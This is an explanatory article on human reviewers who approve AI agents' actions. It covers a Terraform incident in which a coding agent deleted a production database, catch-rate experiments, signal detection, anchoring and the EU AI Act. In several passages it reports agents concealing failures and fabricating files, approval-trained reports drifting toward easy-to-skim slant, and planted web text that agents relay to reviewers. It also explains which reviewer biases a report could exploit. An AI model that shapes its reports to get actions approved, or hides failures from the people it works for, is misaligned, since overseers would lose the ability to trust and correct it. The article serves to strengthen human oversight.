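# Exploitable Cognitive Biases in People Who Approve AI Agents' Actions

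## What a reviewer sees when an AI agent asks for approval

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks as well as write text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts using its tools, takes in the outcome and repeats. The tools may let it edit files, make payments or change a company's servers. The surrounding software, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and can hold some of them back until a person approves.

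In an approval request, the agent pauses, describes an action and waits for a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse it. Approval requests exist because some of an agent's mistakes are hard or impossible to undo. Their weak point is the description, because the reviewer usually has only a command and a few sentences about it to go on, and the agent wrote both. If those sentences happen to play on a weakness in human judgement, the reviewer may approve an action they would have refused after reading a plainer account. Psychologists have catalogued many such weaknesses, but mostly in settings unrelated to AI agents, so it takes some work to find out which ones matter here.

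### One request from start to finish

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. By about 11 p.m., the agent had deleted the live database of a different site, a course platform holding two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev described the sequence of events in his newsletter (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*).

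The tool was Terraform, which creates and removes servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list.

Grigorev had added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He had also changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as if it didn't exist and began to build it all again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, thought it made no sense, and stopped the agent to ask why. The agent explained it correctly, and he cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

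Grigorev then told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then told him that it could not finish the deletion the way it had begun and would run "terraform destroy" instead. It explained that the duplicates had come from Terraform, so removing them through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". That looked logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The state file now listed the whole course platform, so the command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups.

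Grigorev read an announcement and chose not to interrupt. He never clicked a button marked "allow", and the command ran in a mode that skips Terraform's own confirmation question. But the episode had all the parts of an approval request: an action, in this case a two-word command; the agent's report, which gave the action's purpose and a reason for the method; the evidence behind the report (files, logs, the actual condition of the servers), most of which the reviewer does not look at; and a decision. The approval went wrong because the agent described the command by its purpose, removing duplicates, while the command's effect depended on a file that the agent's report did not mention.

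Several checks were open to Grigorev. The costs below are rough estimates, except for the restore time, which is his.

| Check | What it would have revealed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the agent's message | Nothing amiss | Seconds |
| List what the command would remove, before running it | The course platform's database, on a list that should have held only duplicates | A few minutes |
| Find out which state file was in use | The swap | A few minutes, for someone who already suspects one |
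| Look for a backup outside Terraform's reach | That there was none | Minutes to look; 20 to 30 minutes to restore a copy, in the nightly test he built afterwards |

Reading the list would have been enough, because an hour earlier he had stopped the agent after seeing a similar one. Getting the data back took 24 hours and a support contract that added about 10% to his cloud bill, and it worked only because AWS found a copy he could not see. He now has the agent draft a plan, then reads it and runs the commands himself.

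This is one man's account of a bad night, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen. Nothing in it suggests that the agent's message was shaped to get past him; it looks like an ordinary mistake. The account is useful because it is so ordinary. The reviewer was competent, the message was short and sounded sensible, and the fact that would have changed his mind would have taken a few minutes to find.

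Larger jobs widen the gap between an agent's report and the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews research on automation, lists what a conscientious reviewer would have to follow: the model's written reasoning, the tools it picks and their inputs, its changing plans, and its exchanges with other software. All of this appears faster than anyone can read it, and some of it changes or disappears before anyone looks. The reviewer is often also the user, who wants the job finished. In practice, people therefore review the report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

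### How a report becomes curated

Every report leaves things out, and reviewers would not want one that included everything. Here, a curated report is one whose author chose its content, order and wording in a way that favours approval. A report can acquire this slant in two ways, one of which doesn't require anyone to intend it.

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, which makes the kinds of output people liked more probable. Companies also evaluate deployed agents by measures such as how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with approvals. An alert reviewer reads a plan closely and sometimes refuses it, while a tired one approves it because the rationale is fluent. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever the tired reviewer let through, which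 is likely to be confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer then scrutinises those reports a little less closely, and the cycle repeats.

The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop only "potential". They have evidence for its steps, though they do not report a deployed agent whose approval requests grew more slanted in this way. Users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and in tests agents have concealed failures from the people they work for, for instance by substituting another source for one they could not reach or by fabricating a file. Whether the loop forms depends a good deal on how a developer uses approval data. A company that checked a sample of approved actions against the logs and trained on the results would be rewarding accuracy instead. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for the loop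 by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or more skimmable as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue.

An outsider can also influence the reviewer through the agent. Agents read material written by strangers, such as web pages, emails, shared documents and code. Someone who expects an agent to read a page can plant text there, such as a reassurance or a reason for haste, in the hope that the agent will repeat it in its report to the reviewer. An agent that otherwise works properly can include this text in its summary, which gives it the agent's authority instead of a stranger's. Outsiders have more opportunities to do this as organisations let their agents deal with unknown parties on the open internet, which Reid and colleagues say some already do.

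The two routes pose different problems for someone designing an approval procedure. A slant from training should appear in many reports and in the same direction, so comparing a large enough sample of reports with the logs should reveal it. Planted text may appear only once, in the single request its author cares about, so a sample will probably miss it. In both cases, the reviewer sees a reasonable-looking report that makes approval feel like the obvious answer.

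### Bias, and what is easily mistaken for it

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines cognitive biases as systematic deviations from standards of rationality in human thinking. Because these errors go in a predictable direction under predictable conditions, whoever controls the conditions can steer the person making them. Random errors can also lead someone to refuse a harmless action or allow a dangerous one, but nobody can steer a person through them.

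Many bad approvals involve no bias. Some reviewers do not know what the command does, or nobody has given them the fact that matters, and better information would fix this. Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it, as an interview with him notes (Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*), but he did not know that the file had been swapped, which explains a great deal of his case. Other reviewers have forty requests waiting and a minute for each, a problem that more staff would fix. Bias accounts for the bad approvals that remain when reviewers have enough information and time.

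Reasonable trust is harder to separate from bias, because from the outside the two can look identical. Checking costs something, and a reviewer who investigated every request from a reliable agent would be wasting effort. Suppose a check costs *c*, a bad action would cost *L*, and *p* is the probability that the action is bad and the check would reveal it. The check is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

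If the check in Grigorev's case takes five minutes and the only loss counted is the 24 hours (1,440 minutes) of recovery, reading the list saves time on average when the chance of catching a disaster is above 5/1,440, or about one in 290. Most engineers would put the chance higher than that for a command that deletes infrastructure, on a night when the setup had already gone wrong once. For a request to open a text file, *L* is close to zero, so approving at a glance is rational. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own.

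Better evidence comes from an experiment that holds the facts and the available time constant and varies something that carries no information about danger, such as the order of the paragraphs or the confidence of the wording. If approvals change, the reviewers were influenced by something irrelevant to the danger. A single decision can almost never show this. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that establishing a bias takes many decisions and some independent knowledge of the right answer, whereas a court case usually involves only one disputed approval. We can't tell from Grigorev's story whether he was biased that night or made a defensible decision that turned out badly.

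### What makes a bias exploitable

Psychologists have named far more biases than any procedure could guard against, and whoever writes a report can use only some of them. We can sort them by asking three questions.

1. Can the report's author trigger it? The author controls the words, the order, the numbers and the omissions, and sometimes the timing and number of requests. A reviewer's bad night's sleep is outside that control, although an author might still profit from it.
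2. Does it push towards approval? Some biases run the other way. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, leads to needless refusals, which cost money but let nothing dangerous through. A bias that only makes judgement noisier is a problem too, but an author cannot aim it.
3. Does it persist in trained people with something at stake? Much of the evidence on biases comes from volunteers answering questions about which they know little and care less. An effect found in them may shrink or vanish in an engineer whose own database is on the line. It may also survive intact, and only a study of such people can tell.

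A bias for which all three answers are yes is, in the sense used here, exploitable. The answers are seldom equally secure, so each needs a grade for the evidence behind it:

- measured on agent approvals, meaning that people decided whether an agent could take an action and researchers knew which actions were dangerous;
- measured on other AI advice, such as a diagnosis or a risk score that a person could accept or override;
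- measured only in other settings, with no AI involved;
- disputed, because studies contradict one another or attempts to repeat the original result have failed.

The first three grades are ordered by how close the evidence is to the case of interest, a person approving an AI agent's action. A finding about people who weigh risk scores may not apply to people who answer approval requests. A risk score is a number about a situation that already exists, while an approval request describes in prose an action that has not yet happened, and the reviewer often wants that action to go ahead. A large, careful study of doctors can still be stronger evidence than a small, careless one of programmers, because the order reflects closeness, not quality. Each grade applies to a finding rather than to a bias as a whole, so the same bias may have good evidence from AI advice on whether a report can trigger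 it, but only courtroom or laboratory studies on whether experts resist it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias (the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text). Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first that any EU law has named explicitly. They found nothing in the legislative history to explain the choice.

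The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as those covered by safety legislation. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates, but articles written before this summer still give the old one.

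Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that classification depends on the field of use, not the technology, so an agent that cleans up a teaching site's servers is probably not high-risk, while the same agent sorting asylum files probably is. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification just by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service if the system's capabilities make those uses foreseeable.

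For systems within its scope, the article doesn't specify how much a provider must do about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet its duty to enable awareness of the bias just by printing a warning, because the article requires effective oversight. They also argue that the organisation using the system shares the duty, since it controls workload, training and working conditions. Adding more approval requests is not a safe solution either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company that makes a person approve everything its agents do may comply with the article's wording but undermines its purpose.

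Enforcement will be awkward. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps can show that a reviewer spent two seconds on each request, but not how many dangerous requests the reviewer approved. Measuring that requires a set of requests whose right answers are known in advance.

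## Measuring how often reviewers catch a dangerous action

Most organisations that use approval requests already know what share of them reviewers approve. In Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using, a permission prompt is an approval request for a single step, such as one command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of these prompts approved at 93%. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

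Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do, but the figure can't show it, because nearly all requests are harmless and deserve approval. Write *π* for the share of requests that are dangerous, *H* for the catch rate (the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses) and *F* for the false alarm rate (the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses). Then

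approval rate = 1 − *πH* − (1 − *π*)*F*.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer refuses 3% of the harmless ones. She approves 96.9% of all requests if she catches every dangerous one, and 97.0% if she catches none.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so a general reluctance to say no does not explain the 97% approval rate. But people reject plans because they would rather do the work another way, which has little to do with spotting danger, and plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do. The 97% also excludes the many requests that never reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt.

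Reviewers' own ratings of how well they checked can't replace a measurement of what they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code which still passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They had minutes to review finished code, and people who answer an approval prompt in seconds probably don't judge their own vigilance any better.

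### Planted actions

A planted action is a harmful-looking request that a tester inserts and that never runs, whatever the reviewer answers. Because the tester knows the right answer, they can count the refusals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test, using materially incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. The paper's reasoning is that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

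The catch rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses every action will catch all the dangerous ones. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat had blocked every command.

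The catch rate also depends heavily on which action is planted. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied every step an assistant took during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 steps went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant make an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A test built from phone calls would have produced a catch rate of 12%, and one built from public posts 79%. The phone call is also a poor action to plant because some people would consider it helpful, and the right answer has to be beyond dispute.

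### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on agent approvals in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

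The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 16%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other counts follow by subtraction; for example, both the testers and the classifier rejected 137 commands.

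| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a human reviewer added behind such a classifier may tend to miss the same commands it does.

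The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they had little reason to check carefully. An engineer whose own database is at risk might look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, both of which should have raised the catch rate. The experiment can't show which influence was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for people guarding their own systems. The testers' level of expertise is also not entirely clear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them developers.

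Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it was justifying a product change. A week after publishing the result, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company gives no breakdown by command that would let an outsider judge how recognisable the danger was. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepted that the classifier is a better safeguard than constant prompting, but pointed out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

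Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers. If the testers refused almost nothing else, the 13.6% reflects some real ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, but it reflects almost none if they also refused one harmless prompt in eight. Anthropic did measure the classifier earlier, in March, and found that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

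The fall from 17% to 5% may not mean that testers became less attentive. Anthropic writes that the dangerous command came "partway through each session", but doesn't explain how the experimenters chose the moment. If they chose it at random and every session was long enough, the early and late groups should have contained similar people. Otherwise, the late group may have held more careless testers, because someone who reads every prompt works slowly and may never reach the fiftieth, while someone who clicks through gets there quickly. The catch rate would then fall even if nobody's attention had declined. The classifier's rate stayed level, which helps to rule out another explanation, that the later commands were harder to recognise.

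The experiment is a starting point for studying exploitable bias. Anthropic changed the command but does not report varying the agent's account of it, so the result shows how often people miss a danger that is visible in the command. We can't infer from it how much more often they would miss the danger if the agent's account were selective.

### The comparison of real sessions

To support the experiment with data from actual use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. It had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval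 and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

Nobody assigned these users to one mode or the other, so the difference may come from the work they were doing. Anthropic's advice makes this likely. In March it wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and a user who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the sessions in which severe damage was possible. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the human reviewers were excellent. The comparison also starts from flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on what the monitoring flags in each mode. If it flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones there would fall without any gain in safety. The comparison is compatible with the experiment but adds little evidence.

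### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can have a low catch rate because dangerous and harmless requests look alike to her, in which case she needs better information. She can also have one because she sees the difference but rarely refuses anything, in which case she needs to be readier to refuse. Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse yes-or-no judgements, and it distinguishes between these two causes.

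Imagine that each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that she refuses when the impression passes a threshold. Dangerous requests look more alarming on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c* (and unrelated to the *c* that stood for the cost of a check), is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

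*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of request apart. A positive *c* means she leans towards approving and refuses only when her impression of danger is strong.

This example uses the testers' catch rate of 13.6% and a false alarm rate of 3%. The false alarm rate is the share of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse, assuming practically all the prompts they see are harmless.

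*d′* = *z*(0.136) − *z*(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

*c* = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

A reviewer with a *d′* of 0.8 would find a random dangerous request more alarming than a random harmless one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Her criterion strongly favors approval. Simply urging her to refuse more often would block many harmless requests, because at the same sensitivity she would have to refuse 52% of them to catch 80% of the dangerous ones.

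But the two rates come from different groups of people, and *d′* depends heavily on the borrowed rate, the share of harmless prompts refused. The testers' *d′* was 1.2 if they refused 1% of harmless prompts, but only 0.2 if they refused 10%. Anyone planning a test should therefore record both rates for the same reviewers, which takes no extra work because the test already includes harmless requests.

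Two recent experiments measured how often reviewers catch a dangerous action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. A quarter of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description. Another quarter saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and the combined effect of the steps so far, with links to the evidence. Of the other two groups, one saw the short description and the exact action, and the other saw the same facts as the second group, presented as a log in time order. Another pair of rates comes from Yan's participants, who had to allow or deny every step of the simulated day. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each group's overall rates.

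| Reviewers | Share of requests they should refuse | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt (20 people) | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown (20 people) | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Yan, a decision on every step (34 people) | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

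The fuller display raised the catch rate by 31 points, but only part of that gain came from better discrimination. If the criterion had not changed, the rise in *d′* would have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 55% and cut the false alarm rate to about 5%. The rest of the gain came from the volunteers' greater readiness to refuse, which also caused more false alarms. The catch rates alone would not have distinguished these two effects. These values are rough because each group had 20 people.

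All these catch rates are far above 13.6%. The volunteers were no more expert than Anthropic's testers, and Yan had deliberately excluded people who work in software. The difference was how often danger came up. Reviewers should have refused between a third and a half of the requests in these studies, and about a third of the commands in Wauters's game, where players caught two-thirds of the threats. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is much closer to ordinary work. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so reviewers will have a higher catch rate in a test with many planted actions than in ordinary work.

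The criterion can also shift while overall performance stays the same. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Those who received advice accepted a theme on less evidence than those who didn't, but neither accuracy nor *d′* differed reliably between the groups. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but a similar criterion. The task is very different from approving an agent's commands, but it shows how advice could change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy.

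### How many planted actions a test needs

Catch rates from small tests are very imprecise. If reviewers catch 3 of 20 planted actions, the observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

Comparing two conditions takes more. Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers decline over a session as much as Anthropic's testers seemed to, from 17% to 5%. It plants some actions early and others late, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false result if it is not. The number of planted actions in each group is

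*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve for the 5% level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.17 and *p*₂ = 0.05,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103.

So the company needs about 103 early and 103 late planted actions. Ten reviewers who each see one a week would take about five months to get through them all. Smaller effects require many more planted actions, about 775 per group to detect a fall from 17% to 12%.

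The formula is valid only if every planted action is an independent observation, as in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester met only one. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of answers from different people. If each reviewer meets *m* planted actions and the correlation between a reviewer's answers is *r*, the required number of observations grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five planted actions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 103 to 186.

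Anthropic had 1,053 testers but does not report how many were in the early and late groups. With rates of about 17% and 5% in those groups and 13.6% overall, the late group can't have included many more than 300 people, unless some group in between did better than the early one. More than 103 would have been enough to detect a difference this large, but no sample size would remove the doubt about who ended up in which group.

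A company also can't speed up the measurement by planting actions close together. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after one that had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people and may not hold up. If it does, a reviewer who has just learned that a request was a test will do unusually well on the next one, so planted actions need enough ordinary work between them for that alertness to wear off.

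### People supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a danger in the agent's surroundings, whereas in the experiments above the danger was in the agent's request. The danger here was websites whose design steers visitors towards choices against their interest, for example with a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The researchers built one site for each of 16 such designs, all imitating shops, social media or video services. Twenty-two people, who were not told what the study was about, each completed eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, and letting it play counted as approval, while skipping it counted as disagreement.

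Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues report that people did better when supervising in 14 of the 16 designs, but by their figures the rate rose in ten, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two.

The agent probably deserves much of the credit. The researchers had chosen Operator because it did best in an earlier phase without supervision, where it avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five are the study's closest equivalent to approval requests, and the supervisors did much worse on them.

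| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| The other eleven designs, on average | 90% | 98% |

Each figure in the first five rows is based on only ten to twelve people, so the drop for registration, from four out of ten to three out of twelve, means very little. The overall difference between these five designs and the other eleven is too large to dismiss because of small samples.

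Supervising also narrowed what people looked at, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Several participants admitted that they looked only at the product the agent picked and ignored the rest of the page. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

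People thus avoided more manipulations while noticing slightly fewer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to caution, since supervisors often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, whether or not they had spotted the trick. In signal detection terms, that would be a change in criterion without a gain in sensitivity. The study can't confirm this because all 16 sites contained a manipulative design. Without honest sites for comparison, it can't measure the false alarm rate, which is how often the same caution would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

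## Anchoring: how far the first rating moves a reviewer

An approval request can contain numbers, such as a risk rating of 10 out of 100, an estimated cost or a count of the files a command will touch. The agent supplies these numbers, and the reviewer usually reads them before making her own estimate. Anchoring is the shift in her later judgement towards such a number, which is called the anchor.

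Tversky and Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and before each estimate they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% for the group that started from 10 and 45% for the group that started from 65, so a 55-point difference in an arbitrary number moved the median by 20 points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

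A true number can mislead in the same way if it measures something other than what the person is judging. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an experiment in which most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red than on a single draw from a bag that is half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. They think people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. They expected the same mistake to make people underestimate how often complex systems fail, because each part looks safe.

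An agent's plan is also a chain of steps. Suppose a report accurately gives each of 50 steps a 1% chance of causing damage. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one step causes damage is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A reviewer who starts from 1% and adjusts upwards may stop far below that. This extrapolates from bets on marbles, but it shows how a report could anchor a reviewer even if all its figures are accurate.

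### Two explanations, both in trouble

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Later researchers added that people stop at the first value that seems plausible, so they end up at the end of the plausible range nearer the anchor. If this is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered experiments with 898 people. Two used ordinary estimation questions, such as the length of a river or the top speed of a house cat. Anchors had large effects in both, but a time limit did not increase those effects. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02. The river experiment was a weak test, because people with a time limit answered in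 half the time but reported feeling no more hurried than the others. This is less of a problem in the house cat experiment, where participants had seven seconds per question.

The other main explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether a number could be right, they look for reasons it might be, and they still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate. A reviewer who reads "risk: 10" would first think of reasons the command is harmless. Röseler and colleagues write that later experiments have falsified this account too. Psychologists therefore know much more about when anchoring occurs than about why, which makes it harder to design a remedy from theory.

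### Which anchors still work in large studies

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated tests of 13 well-known psychological effects with 36 groups of participants, 25 of them in the United States. In the anchoring tests, participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low and then gave an estimate. The table gives the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

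| Question | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 5,362 | 1.17 |
| Population of Chicago | 5,284 | 1.79 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 5,627 | 2.23 |
| Babies born per day in the United States | 5,609 | 2.42 |

All four effects were statistically significant in each of the 36 groups, which is rare in psychology. Two other effects in the same project, both about the influence of images people barely notice, did not replicate at all.

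*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results by Schley and Weingarten, found a smaller average effect across the whole literature, about 0.83 standard deviations. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias. At that size, someone who saw a high anchor would give a higher estimate than someone who saw a low one about 72% of the time. But results varied widely between studies, and chance accounts for only about 6% of that variation, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular setting.

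Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor came from a random source, when it measured something different from the quantity in question, and when it was incidental, meaning it was present but nobody asked people to consider it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, also found larger effects for anchors that weren't random, across 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than early reports had suggested.

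Incidental anchors have the weakest support. In a 2008 experiment by Critcher and Gilovich, 207 people read about a new phone. Those told it was called the P97 predicted that 58% of its sales would be in the United States, while those told it was called the P17 predicted 52%. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a forum discussion of this literature, cites a much larger replication that found no effect, with 6,826 people giving averages of 49.9% and 49.0%. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a re-analysis on a statistics blog, also found little support for incidental anchoring and notes that Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020.

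Designers of approval screens therefore don't need to worry about version numbers and ticket numbers. A risk rating is different because it measures what the reviewer has to judge and comes from a source that seems knowledgeable. Unfortunately, a sensible reviewer would take the rating into account for the same reasons.

### The weight of advice

To measure how far a rating moves someone, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. If *x* is the first estimate, *a* the advice and *y* the final estimate, the weight of advice is

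*w* = (*y* − *x*) / (*a* − *x*).

Suppose a reviewer first puts the risk of an action at 60 out of 100. The agent rates it at 10, and she settles on 40. Then

*w* = (40 − 60) / (10 − 60) = −20 / −50 = 0.4.

She has moved 40% of the way to the agent's rating. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the rating, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. A negative weight would mean she moved away from it, perhaps because she distrusted it. The formula doesn't work when her first estimate equals the agent's rating, because the denominator is then zero.

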